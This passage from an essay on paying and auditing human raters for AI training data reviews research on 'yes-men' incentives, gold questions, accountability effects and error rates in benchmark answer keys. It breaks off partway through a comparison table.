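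A rating platform probably could not run this scheme in full. To learn how accurate its auditors are, it would need many items with answers known from elsewhere. Hints also differ between raters, since a newcomer has heard less than someone who has read the auditor's corrections for months. Raters might not want to reveal what they had heard, because it could look like admitting to sharing test questions on a platform that worries about this. And where the hint is clear, the bonus has to be very steep to make anyone read, which means large losses for unlucky raters who may already be poorly paid.

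A rougher version looks more practical. The platform could ask raters "Which answer do you think is right?" and then "Which answer will the auditor give?", and pay only for the second. Raters would have no financial reason to misreport the first, and the platform wouldn't need to know any variances. But raters would read carefully only where reading helped them predict the auditor, so on an item where the auditor has a well-known quirk, their first answer might be honest but careless. The platform also couldn't use the first answer to decide who keeps the job, or raters would start predicting the auditor there too.

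### Ranking raters, and who does the judging

Employers can also reward raters for beating one another, for instance by offering the next project to the top tenth. Economists call this a tournament. *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Cummins and Nyman, 2013) analyses one in which employees gather private information and use it to make an investment decision. It finds that competition can turn the employees into yes-men, whose decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. An earlier version, *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007), traces this to a supervisor with a strong prior opinion and to a lack of later information. Gold questions fit that description rather well, because whoever writes the key settles the answer before anybody starts, and new evidence about it may never arrive unless raters contest the question.

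In the tournament model, the risk of yes-men can push incentives and effort either down to zero or above the efficient level. The essay example suggests why. A rater who cares only about money shades for any bonus, however small, but one who reads carefully has better evidence and so puts a weight of 75% on the hint, against 86% for one who skims. A small bonus can therefore be worse than either no bonus or a larger one, because it causes shading without encouraging much careful reading. An employer who will get shading anyway may want to pay for extra effort to reduce it, while one who finds the shading too harmful should pay no bonus.

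Cummins and Nyman find that the problem shrinks under individual contracts, or when competitors face more closely related sources of uncertainty. A platform that insists on ranking should therefore compare raters who label similar items. The 2007 version also suggests evaluation by committee, so that one supervisor's opinion counts for less. In the essay example, averaging three auditors with independent errors cuts the variance of the reference grade from 2 to 2/3. Even with an equally clear hint about that average, the report is then worth as much as an honest grade with a variance of 3.8, rather than 10. This makes it slightly better than the skimmer's grade on flat pay. Three auditors who trained together and share quirks would help much less.

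Castro-Pires (2023), in *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations*, finds conditions under which a forced ranking is the better method for a firm that has to motivate both a worker and the manager who evaluates the worker. He also shows that the firm never needs a rating scale with more than two grades. But pay in his model depends partly on the team's output, which everyone can verify. A labelling company that pools everybody's labels has no comparable check on a small team.

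All of these models treat the supervisor as one person with one opinion, but in practice a worker's result depends on which supervisor does the judging. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) compares the ratings that the same people received from different supervisors at a Scandinavian service company with about 13,000 employees, using records from 2004 to 2014. Moving to a supervisor who rated one standard deviation higher raised a worker's rating by 32%. One year under a high-rating supervisor (at the 90th percentile) instead of a low-rating one (at the 10th) was worth between 6% and 12% of a year's salary over the worker's later career, according to the abstract, or 8% to 16% according to the main text.

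Frederiksen and colleagues found that teams under high-rating supervisors also did better on objective measures. Staff on these teams were more satisfied and less likely to leave, and the supervisors themselves earned more. The researchers conclude that the ratings are not arbitrary, since at least part of the difference seems to come from good managers getting more out of people. They therefore urge caution about forcing all supervisors onto the same curve.

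That explanation applies to some labelling projects but not others. The leads of *Aegis2.0* sent raters corrections with reasons and gave them time to revise, which could well have made the raters better. Someone who writes a hidden answer key has no contact with the raters and can hardly inspire them to work harder. If raters do worse against one key than another of equal difficulty, the more likely reason is that the people who wrote the keys have different opinions or make different mistakes.

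Uncertain evaluators can also err in a predictable direction. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* models managers who want to be accurate but feel worse about marking somebody too low than too high. When their evidence is imprecise, they give a grade above their best estimate. An auditor of safety labels might similarly err on the side of caution by flagging whatever looks doubtful. Raters could anticipate this without any hint about the particular item, and would then label items "unsafe" on weaker evidence. The same model implies that well-defined criteria reduce the bias, so clear guidelines may help honest raters by making the auditor less prone to it.

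### Raters who can only work or guess

Economic research on yes-men began with managers and offices. Liu and colleagues apply the same kind of contract theory to people who compare chatbot answers, but they don't model yes-men, because their rater either reads carefully or flips a coin.

Their formula for a single item shows why this matters. Let η again be the share of items that the rater treats with care. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

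1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2).

If a careful rater and the expert are likely to prefer the same answer, the product of the two brackets is positive and care raises agreement. If they lean in opposite directions, the product is negative and care lowers agreement. For example, when p = 0.8 and pₑ = 0.2, a rater who flips a coin on every item agrees with the expert 50% of the time. One who judges half of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest agrees 41% of the time, and a fully careful rater agrees only 32% of the time.

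Liu and colleagues think a rater and an expert are unlikely to disagree on most items, and they are surely right. But the two can agree on most items and still lean in opposite directions on many. Suppose the rater and the expert each have an 80% chance of preferring the same answer on 70% of items, and lean in opposite directions, as above, on the other 30%. A careful, honest rater can then expect an agreement score of about 57%, only seven percentage points above a rater who never reads anything.

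A third rater, whom the model excludes, knows which answer the expert tends to prefer and always picks it. This rater agrees with the expert 80% of the time on both kinds of item. Predicting the expert gains about four times as much over flipping coins as honest care does. Liu and colleagues do mention an earlier model, by Hao and Duan, in which raters misreport strategically to pull the final result towards their own preferences, whereas Prendergast's worker only wants to match the person who decides the pay.

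The omission affects what an audit can establish. Within their model, Liu and colleagues prove that average agreement captures all the evidence about effort in the agreement data, if the employer knows how closely the rater's preferences match the expert's. A high score then indicates that the rater worked carefully. But if raters can predict the expert's answers, a high score may show only that they guess well, and auditing more items will measure that guessing more precisely.

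Even without this problem, the audits require many labels. On three of the four datasets, it takes 100 to 500 inspected labels at best to tell a rater who is careful on nearly every item from one who cuts corners on a tenth or a fifth of them. It takes so many because most comparisons in those datasets are close calls, on which a careful choice looks much like a coin flip. In the fourth dataset, Skywork, one answer is usually clearly better, and far fewer labels are enough. The rater's likeness to the expert also matters. To estimate effort equally well from agreement alone, an employer needs roughly nine times as many audited items for a rater whose average likeness c is 0.2 as for one whose c is 0.6. Liu and colleagues propose checking raters against their own earlier answers instead, which requires no expert.

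They also compare two ways of turning the score into pay: a fixed bonus for everyone above a pass mark, and a bonus proportional to the score. Both fall short of what the employer could achieve by observing quality directly. Auditing four times as many items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under the proportional bonus, but only to a little under half under the pass mark. This is a good argument for proportional pay if raters can only work or guess. In the mixed batch above, though, a bonus proportional to agreement above 50% would pay the rater who predicts the expert about four times as much as the careful, honest one. An employer who knew how much honest raters differ from the expert would expect honest care to produce a score of about 57% and find 80% suspicious, but one who didn't know would probably hold the 80% rater up as an example to the others.

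## How raters learn what the auditor expects

A rater who scores 80% by always picking the answer the expert prefers must first find out what the expert prefers. Raters can infer this from the corrections, revised guidelines and answers to gold questions that employers give them, and from talking to one another. Most of this is ordinary training, and it often improves the work, but raters can also learn something from each correction about the person who made it.

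### The mix of answers in the key

Raters can get a false idea of the work even when the answer key has no mistakes. Le, Edmonds and colleagues tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (2010), using a job for a large online retailer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a shopper's search and a product it had returned, and chose one of four labels. For the search "iphone", an actual iPhone was "Matching", while an iPhone case was "Not Matching". The other two labels were "Off Topic" and "Spam".

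The job drew 255 workers, and the software split them at random into five groups with the same instructions and pay. The retailer's experts had judged the gold questions beforehand, and the groups differed only in the mix of correct answers among those questions. Workers first had to get through 20 gold questions, then answered five more for every 20 items. After a wrong answer, they saw the right one and the reason for it. Workers who made too many mistakes got a warning and, if they didn't improve, lost access to the job.

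"Not Matching" was the correct label for 82.67% of the test items, which were used to measure raters' performance. Among the gold questions, its share ranged from 8% in group 1 to 84% in group 5. In the table, accuracy is the share of a rater's labels that were correct. Precision is the share of the results labelled "Not Matching" by the rater that really were, and recall is the share of the truly "Not Matching" results that the rater labelled that way.

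| Group | "Not Matching" in the gold questions | "Matching" in the gold questions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 90.9% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 58% | 70.8% | 89.5% | 71.4% |
| 3 | 47.3% | 45.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 56% | 34.7% | 76.3% | 91.7% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 84% | 12.7% | 79.0% | 91.5% | 82.8% |

The more often raters had seen "Not Matching" in the key, the more often they used it. Based on precision and recall, group 1 gave this label to roughly 64% of the test items and group 5 to roughly 75%. Raising the label's share of the key by 76 percentage points therefore raised its use by about 11 points, so raters still relied mostly on what they saw on the screen.

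Group 5 was the most accurate, presumably because its gold questions looked most like the real work. But a worker who answered "Not Matching" every time would have scored 82.67%, higher than any group's average. Le and colleagues therefore also looked at precision, which was highest in group 3, where the two main answers were about equally common.

Group 3 also did best when Le and colleagues collected five labels for each item and took the majority's answer. Its majority vote was right 87.67% of the time, against 85% in group 5, even though group 5's members were individually more accurate. This is probably because voting cancels out mistakes that differ from rater to rater, but not a bias they all learned from the key. Le and colleagues say that group 3 did best on every measure of the combined labels, but their figures show slightly higher recall for group 5, at 92.1% against 91.9%.

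These gaps are small, and the paper reports no significance tests. Only 25 people in group 3 and 17 in group 5 passed the initial questions. The pass rate was also higher in group 3, at 93% compared with 72% to 81% in the other groups, so the groups may have ended up with somewhat different kinds of people.

The mix of answers in the gold questions would sway an honest rater too, so these raters were not necessarily telling the employer what it wanted to hear. Suppose that a product's description favours "Matching" over "Not Matching" by three to one, and ignore the two rarer labels. In group 5's gold questions, "Not Matching" was about 6.6 times as common as "Matching". A rater who took those questions as typical would put the chance of "Not Matching" at about 69% and choose it. In group 1, "Matching" was about nine times as common, and a rater with the same description would put the chance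 of "Not Matching" below 4%. Both raters would be reporting what they believe, but the one in group 1 would usually be wrong about such products because the gold questions misrepresented how common each answer is.

The experiment therefore shows that raters learn the distribution of answers in a key and apply it to other items. It doesn't show that they give up their own beliefs, because the key was right about each item, as far as anyone knew, and nobody asked the raters what they privately thought.

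Some raters probably used the pattern dishonestly. Le and colleagues had seen workers who don't try to answer honestly and who, if they think 80% of the answers are A, "will answer A every time". The researchers set unusually high pay partly to attract some workers like this, but the results don't distinguish them from honest workers.

Raters can also bring expectations from one job to the next. In earlier versions of the same task, about 80% of the items were "Matching", and Le and colleagues warn that returning raters may have expected the same mix. This might be why even group 5 used "Not Matching" too rarely.

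### When feedback teaches the task

Although raters learn this much from a key, one experiment at Amazon gives employers a good reason to show them the answers. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues asked workers to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces. A box's score was the area it shared with the key's box, divided by the total area the two covered. A missed face scored zero. With standard pay, the average score was 73.7 out of 100, and it fell as the number of faces rose.

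The researchers then tried five standard ways to improve the work:

- Paying for each photograph according to its number of faces brought the average down to 69.1.
- Low basic pay with a bonus for each correct box brought it down to 59.5.
- Splitting crowded photographs into small jobs gave 67.5 or 71.7, depending on who had located the faces beforehand.
- Passing a photograph from one worker to the next for additions and corrections gave 55.6.
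- Visible gold, meaning gold questions whose answers workers see straight after responding, raised it to 75.5.

Visible gold was the only method that beat standard pay. Workers didn't know which photographs were tests until they had finished them. They then saw their own boxes beside the key's, a score for each, and the number of faces they had missed. The average rose to 79.3 with an improved version, which set more tests at the start and fewer later, and kept a running score at the top of the screen. It also paid bonuses for good work and could block workers who failed three tests in a row.

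These workers already knew what a face was, and the improved version helped most with the crowded photographs, so the feedback probably worked mainly by getting them to look harder at the back row. Quality declined as workers went on when all the gold questions came at the start, but it held steady when the tests continued. Workers shouldn't forget how to draw a box so quickly, which suggests that much of the benefit came from reminding them that somebody was checking. Workers who could earn a bonus for accuracy did no better than those who were only warned that they could lose future tasks for poor work.

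The gain probably overstates how much workers learned. Many left after meeting a few checks. The researchers count these departures in the method's favour, which is reasonable from an employer's point of view, but the average can rise simply because the worst workers leave. The same dataset supplied both the gold answers and the answers used to score everything else. If its boxes tended to stop at the hairline, for example, a worker who learned to stop there would count as more accurate.

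Hettiachchi and colleagues also left out photographs of cartoon characters and statues, so that there would be a definite right answer. Feedback on those photographs would have taught workers the most about the auditor. From feedback on a statue, for example, workers would have learned whether this employer counts a stone face as a face, which is useful to know but is a fact about the employer. The researchers leave the effect of visible gold when the answers are imperfect to future work.

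A worker who missed a face in an image can look again and see it, but a rater who learns that the answer in the key is "unsafe" may be unable to tell whether they overlooked a danger or the auditor was over-cautious. A reason helps if the rater can check it and apply it to other responses. A rater told "the dose is above the maximum on the packet" would learn something about medicines, whereas one told "we prefer to avoid this topic" would learn something about the company. Learning about the company is also part of learning the task when the company's wishes determine the right answer.

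An employer could find out which kind of learning has happened by comparing the rater's answers with those of a second expert who had no part in the feedback. The auditor described earlier wrongly flags 60% of the safe responses that mention medicines. Suppose the second expert wrongly flags only 5% of them. A rater who correctly calls these responses safe agrees with the auditor 40% of the time and with the second expert 95% of the time. After enough corrections, the rater starts calling them all unsafe. Agreement with the auditor rises to 60%, while agreement with the second expert falls to 5%. If the feedback had taught the rater something true about medicines, agreement with the second expert should have risen as well.

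Hettiachchi and colleagues advise employers to choose gold questions that are representative of the work and also cover unusual and ambiguous cases. These aims conflict when unusual cases are rare, because a short set of gold questions that covers them all will make them look common. Le and colleagues found that individual raters were most accurate with a representative mix, while the majority vote was most accurate with an even mix. An employer who buys one label per item might therefore want a different mix from one who buys five.

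### Answering to someone whose views are known

Psychologists have long studied people who expect to justify their judgements to somebody else, a situation they call accountability. A rater who expects an audit is in a similar position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while the others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant. Of those expecting a conversation, some were told that the other person was consistently liberal, some that the person was consistently conservative, and some nothing about the person's views.

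Among people who had time to write down their thoughts first, opinions moved towards the audience's views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal, the anonymous group averaged 4.80. Those who expected to talk to a liberal averaged 5.49, and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37.

People who didn't know their partner's views averaged 4.68, close to the anonymous group, but their thinking was more complex. The researchers scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for how far they recognised different sides of a question and connected them. This group scored 2.05, against 1.56 for the anonymous group and 1.66 and 1.76 for the groups that knew their partner's views. Not knowing those views apparently made people consider more possible objections.

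In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, people shifted their opinions toward their audience's only after they had time to think. When participants had to give an opinion before writing down their thoughts, the audience made no significant difference to it, which did not fit the researchers' earlier idea that people might conform as a lazy shortcut. When participants wrote their thoughts first, the shift had already begun in their notes, which they believed were confidential. Those who expected a liberal partner wrote down more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than those who expected a conservative. The researchers concluded that participants had tried to see the issue from their partner's point of view and had adopted part of it. A rater who does this with an auditor may experience it as careful thinking.

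The order of tasks could matter for raters too. In one experiment, people who had already given their opinions, and expected to defend them, wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than people who answered anonymously. An employer who asks raters to choose a label and then explain it may get a better defence of the label without improving the label itself. It might be wiser to ask raters for the considerations on both sides first. But in the experiment, knowing the audience's views also had its effect when people wrote their thoughts first, so this order seems safest when raters don't know what the auditor thinks.

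This study covered political opinions, which have no correct answers, and participants were not paid for agreement. They also had only one description of their partner, while raters learn about their audience from months of corrections. Raters have more money at stake too, but many of their items have a right answer that they can check.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on accountability and asked, among other things, whether being accountable changes how people think or only what they say they think. The answer determines whether an employer can recover honest labels. A rater who privately disagrees with the auditor could still answer honestly when asked the unpaid question "Which answer do you think is right?" A rater who has come to believe the auditor would give the auditor's answer to both the paid and the unpaid question.

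In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that some people move towards their audience's views without noticing, while others do it deliberately and "snap back" when the audience disappears. He calls the deliberate kind an elastic-band shift.

Trust may affect whether raters come to believe the auditor's mistakes or only copy them. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) studied people who adapt a message to what their audience thinks. Their message was more closely tied to what they later remembered when they were trusting. If the same applies to raters, those who trust the auditor are more likely to adopt the auditor's mistakes as their own beliefs, while sceptical raters copy the mistakes only as long as doing so benefits them.

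Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. To think more self-critically, people need to expect an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and to feel no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done. A new rater may well meet these conditions. After a few months of seeing the key's answers, the rater knows a good deal about the audience's views. The feedback that corrects raters' mistakes therefore also gradually removes one of the conditions for careful thought. Raters can also lose respect for the audience, as the expert might have when a less qualified reviewer marked down their work.

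Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on how to manage intelligence analysts, cite psychological research in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic or led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. Other studies they cite found that it made people more defensive or easier to distract with irrelevant details. Citing Prendergast's work on yes-men, they also warn that a system built to satisfy the politicians who read the reports could encourage analysts to support those politicians' flawed views.

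Tetlock and Mellers distinguish improvement from adjustment by imagining three analysts who are equally good at telling countries that are developing nuclear weapons from countries that aren't. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, another demands strong evidence, and the third is in between. Unless accountability gives analysts more skill or better information, it can only change how much evidence they require, so they raise fewer false alarms but miss more weapons programs, or the reverse.

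Between group 3 and group 5, the share of "Not Matching" search results that raters caught rose from 77% to 83%, but the share of other results they wrongly called "Not Matching" also rose, from roughly 28% to 37%. One reading is that these raters had become readier to say "Not Matching" without getting better at telling when it was true. Between group 1 and group 3, raters caught a larger share of the "Not Matching" results and had a lower false-alarm rate, so they probably did judge better. The groups were small, and the false-alarm rates are rough estimates from the published averages, so this is only suggestive.

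Employers sometimes try to judge raters' reasons instead of their answers, as Meta's team did. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts judged this way may put their effort into persuading superiors that they have been rigorous. Supervisors with a firm idea of the right conclusion may also think less of reasoning that leads to a different one.

It is less clear how strongly this applies at work. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment in which advertising professionals took part in a simulated meeting, found that accountability can lead people to emphasise "socially acceptable" information, meaning whatever suits the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate information. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability had no significant effect on people's moral judgements. It cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many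 studies, in which the effect of accountability on people who rate others' performance varied greatly, depending partly on whether they answered to a superior or to the person they were rating.

### Guidelines, corrections and colleagues

Many raters start with little guidance. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 87% said that they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. These are the workers' own assessments, but they suggest that raters often have to learn the task from reviewers' corrections. Le and colleagues expected many workers to consult the instructions only after making a mistake.

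Better training teaches people the reasons for the rules as well as the rules. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes this approach for content moderators, who decide whether online material breaks a platform's rules. Microsoft teaches them why it has each policy, periodically checks their decisions for consistency, and coaches them as laws and policies change. Understanding why a rule exists lets a moderator apply it to a case no auditor has marked. Moderators who have only seen corrections have to guess from similar cases, and may keep following an auditor's old decisions after the rule has changed.

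When guidelines are vague, raters have to guess more about what the auditor expects. Facebook (2020) named subjective or ambiguous guidelines as one source of inconsistency in human reviewers' decisions, along with mistakes from fatigue and pressure. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) describes human error and subjective measurement as also inherent in many audits of moderators' work.

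Moderators are also tested with honeypots made from cases the employer has already reviewed. TSPA, a professional association for people in this field, calls this reverse quality sampling in *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* and warns that older cases may not reflect what moderators now encounter. Workers may also come to recognise gold questions if the set is small.

Talking to colleagues can make an auditor's habits much easier to spot. Suppose a rater is sure that four responses about medicines are safe, and the auditor flags three of them. This would happen about once in 2,100 times if the auditor wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, but about a third of the time if the auditor wrongly flagged 60% of safe responses about medicines. Four cases are enough to make a confident rater suspicious. But if one item in 20 is a gold question, and one gold question in ten is a safe response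 about medicines, a rater has to label about 800 items to see four such cases. Ten raters who compare notes need to label only about 80 items each.

The calculation assumes that raters are sure of their own answers. A newcomer who sees the same three corrections may reasonably conclude that responses about medicines are unsafe. The newcomer has learned the auditor's quirk but mistakes it for a fact about medicines, and will repeat the error without trying to please anyone.

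At OpenAI, contractors seem to work out some standards together. The instructions that Cox obtained told reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" when they suspected that a rater had used AI. One contractor told Cox that many people post examples in chat channels and ask, "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. This one account doesn't show how common the practice is or how often the answers are right. But when nobody can check who wrote a text, reviewers who follow the group's opinion and colleagues who help form it are close to playing Keynes's beauty contest.

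Honest raters also have to consider this opinion. Another contractor described AI use as "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed immediately. Someone who naturally works quickly, or whose style resembles a chatbot's, therefore has good reason to slow down or write differently, even though neither change improves the labels. Because reviewers keep their reasons secret, a wrongly accused rater has nothing specific to dispute.

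An appeal could correct the auditor, but only if the rater knows what to contest. Hettiachchi and colleagues say one advantage of visible gold is that workers can see the expected answer and report it if it looks wrong. They recommend that employers give workers a way to flag flawed questions. If somebody other than the auditor decides the dispute, the employer can also learn about the auditor's quirks from appeals.

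But appealing may not be worth a rater's time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour among the workers they surveyed. At that rate, a rater who spends ten unpaid minutes contesting a mark loses $2.50. If the employer has audited 100 of the rater's items, a successful appeal raises the agreement score by one percentage point. That could save the job of a rater just below the cut-off, but most raters would do better to accept the mark and give the auditor's answer next time. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that raters agree with the auditor.

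### Software as the auditor

Some automated checkers only apply a human's answers. In the Amazon experiment, software compared each worker's boxes with the key and gave feedback immediately. It applied the same standard to everyone and added no judgment of its own, so any quirks in its marks came from the key or the scoring formula.

Other checkers, such as the AI detector GPTZero, estimate whether a person or a machine wrote a text. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors because, according to the instructions that Cox obtained, "They are not reliable." Reviewers are also not allowed to use AI to write feedback or to translate. The labour supplier Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in "tools and systems to detect misuse", but did not say what these are or how much people check their results.

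An unreliable detector could do more harm as an auditor than an equally unreliable person, because a tired reviewer's mistakes are hard to predict, while software often makes the same mistake whenever the same feature appears. Suppose a human reviewer is wrong on a random 10% of yes/no items, and a program is wrong on only 5%, but always on the same recognisable kind. Raters who want to match the human do best to answer honestly whenever they are sure, but those who want to match the program do best to answer all of that 5% wrongly.

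Raters may also be able to run the software themselves before submitting an answer. They then don't need to predict the auditor, because they can revise the work until it passes. If the software is an AI detector, an honest writer whose work is wrongly flagged could spend time rewording sentences that were already fine.

A checker trained on earlier raters' labels would be a single auditor, but its answers would be predictions of what those raters would have said, including any prejudice they shared and any habits they had picked up from their own auditors. A new rater who learned to match the checker would be learning to agree with the earlier raters.

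## Errors in the answer key and how they spread into the labels

A reward model trained on earlier raters' labels can also choose the gold questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose this for comparisons of chatbot answers, where an employer often has no obviously correct answer to put in the key. They want gold questions to have answers that are certain, because if careful people split evenly on an item, the employer can't tell from a mismatch whether the rater read it. They also want these questions to have the same format as the ordinary items and come from the same pool, so that raters treat both alike.

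Their method first uses a reward model to estimate, for every comparison in the pool, the probability that people prefer the first answer. The comparisons with probabilities furthest from one half become the gold questions, and experts can then remove bad ones. The team recommends using a few dozen to a hundred, since raters can game a small set more easily.

The team tested whether the model's confidence was meaningful by comparing its choices with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. Among the 10% of comparisons where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time in most of the datasets. The labels in one dataset came from GPT-4, an AI model, so the match there shows only that two models agree.

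The team then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot answers and picked the safer one in each. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and everyone earned £1, plus 50p if they got both right. For half of the people, the gold questions looked like the others. For the other half, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus, a common kind of attention check in surveys.

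People who got both ordinary-looking gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven items, and people who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, but the evidence is thin. Each version had only 45 people, and even the larger gap is less than one item per person, since one item out of seven is 14 percentage points.

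One of the instructed questions shows how a bonus can override a rater's judgement. The user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media. Response 1 advises against it, Response 2 explains how to do it, and an added sentence told raters to select Response 2 for the bonus. A rater who picked the safer response, as the job required, lost 50p. Few people would mistake that added sentence for an opinion about safety, but an ordinary key with a wrong answer also pays raters to choose that answer, and they don't know it is arbitrary.

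### What easy gold questions miss

Questions whose answers are certain are mostly easy, so they measure attention better than judgement. Suppose two raters both get 98% of the easy comparisons right, but one gets 80% of the hard ones right and the other 55%. Both would get the same score on these gold questions. The Prolific experiment could not have revealed the difference either, because its seven ordinary items were also easy. The team had kept only comparisons for which a reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above 90%.

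The two requirements also conflict. If the gold questions are the most clear-cut comparisons in the pool, they are not typical of it. A rater who works this out can read just enough of each item to see whether the answer is obvious, answer the obvious ones correctly, and guess at random on the rest. This rater would pass every test but provide no useful labels for the items where the employer most needs help.

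A key chosen by a reward model also rewards raters for agreeing with that model. Suppose the model has learned to strongly favor longer answers. Some of its highest-confidence comparisons will then pair a long wrong answer with a short right one, and raters who pick the right one will fail. An expert who reviews the questions afterwards may catch these errors, but only by disagreeing with a high-confidence label. If nobody catches them, the raters who pass will be the ones who share the model's preference for longer answers, and their labels may train the next reward model.

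### How often answer keys are wrong

The best evidence on errors in answer keys comes from AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with prepared answers. Outsiders can check many of these answers, whereas labelling companies usually keep their answer keys private.

Some of the highest error rates are in benchmarks that test whether an AI system can turn a question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in two widely used benchmarks, with human experts making every final decision. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one benchmark and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in the other. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. The errors remained even though both benchmark teams had checked their work. One team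 had two people work independently before an expert reviewed the result, and the other had corrected 45% of its examples in one round of checks and 5% in the next.

Estimates of a key's error rate also depend heavily on who checks it. According to *SALUS* (2026), one group reported 106 errors in a set of database questions, or 6.91% of the examples it examined, while another reported errors in 50.1% of the same set.

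*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. For biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers looked at each question and its author could reply. It rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. FutureHouse, an AI research organisation, estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

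A team at Alibaba reviewed the whole benchmark for *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so the share of wrong answers is much smaller than these numbers might suggest. Still, AI models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the team corrected the question or its answer. One question was about a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. It asked for the acceptance rate if both are the same model. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but a specialist who gave that answer would have been marked wrong, because the answer in the key was that small numerical differences between computing routines put the rate below 1.

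The organisers probably made the key worse by accepting only questions that leading AI models of the time got wrong. If the key is wrong and a model gives the right answer, the model is marked wrong and the question is accepted. The filter therefore removes many sound questions and keeps many with wrong answers. Employers who choose gold questions by a reward model's confidence have roughly the opposite problem, since they keep the questions on which the model's output matches the key.

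Answer keys for ordinary exams contain far fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none among 48 questions in two other exams. The researchers checked by hand only the questions on which at most one AI model agreed with the key, so they would have missed any mistakes that several models shared with it.

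Answer keys for finer judgements are likely to contain more errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares two independent sets of labels for AI models' solutions. The two sets agreed on 95.6% of solutions about whether the final answer was correct, but on only 79.3% about whether the reasoning contained an error. When two yes/no labels disagree, one must be wrong, so the average error rate of the two sets on the reasoning question must be at least 10%.

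An error rate of 10% thus seems plausible for a key that covers hard questions, and pessimistic for one that covers only obvious ones.

Reviewers who check finished work can make one kind of error much more often than the other. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one person judged whether image labels were correct. On test images with known answers, this person never rejected a correct label but passed 29% of the 14 wrong ones. With one reviewer and so few wrong labels, the exact rate means little. A reviewer like this is too lenient, but gives raters no reason to be dishonest, because correct labels always pass. Auditors who reject correct labels do give raters a reason.

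Raters may not notice if someone changes their labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. An employer who lets reviewers overwrite labels therefore can't count on the original raters to object to a reviewer's mistakes.

### Raters who adapt to the key

An answer key usually covers only a small share of the items, so its errors would do little harm if they affected only those items. They spread to other items because raters adapt to the key, or because employers remove the raters who disagree with it or give their votes less weight.

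A database example in Jin and colleagues' audit shows how raters could adapt to an error in the key. The question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the key uses the figure for "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. If a labelling company used this as a gold question, a rater who left out kindergarten would lose a point and see the key's answer with its explanation. A rater who wants to keep the job would sensibly include kindergarten from then on whenever a question mentions grades 1 to 12.

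The number of wrong labels then depends on how many items share the feature. If 10 of 100 gold questions share a feature that the key gets wrong, and the gold questions are typical of the work, about 10,000 items in a project of 100,000 have it too. Raters who have learned the key's error will mislabel most of those, although the employer made only ten mistakes. Ten unrelated typing mistakes would not spread beyond the key.

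### Raters who are removed

Unrelated errors in the key can still lead to good raters losing their jobs, and predictable errors can favour worse raters over better ones. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of yes/no items, all of a kind that raters can recognise. An honest rater is right 95% of the time on every kind of item. Another rater has learned the pattern of errors and tries to predict the key, succeeding 90% of the time on every kind of item.

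| | Honest rater | Rater who has learned the quirk |
|---|---|---|
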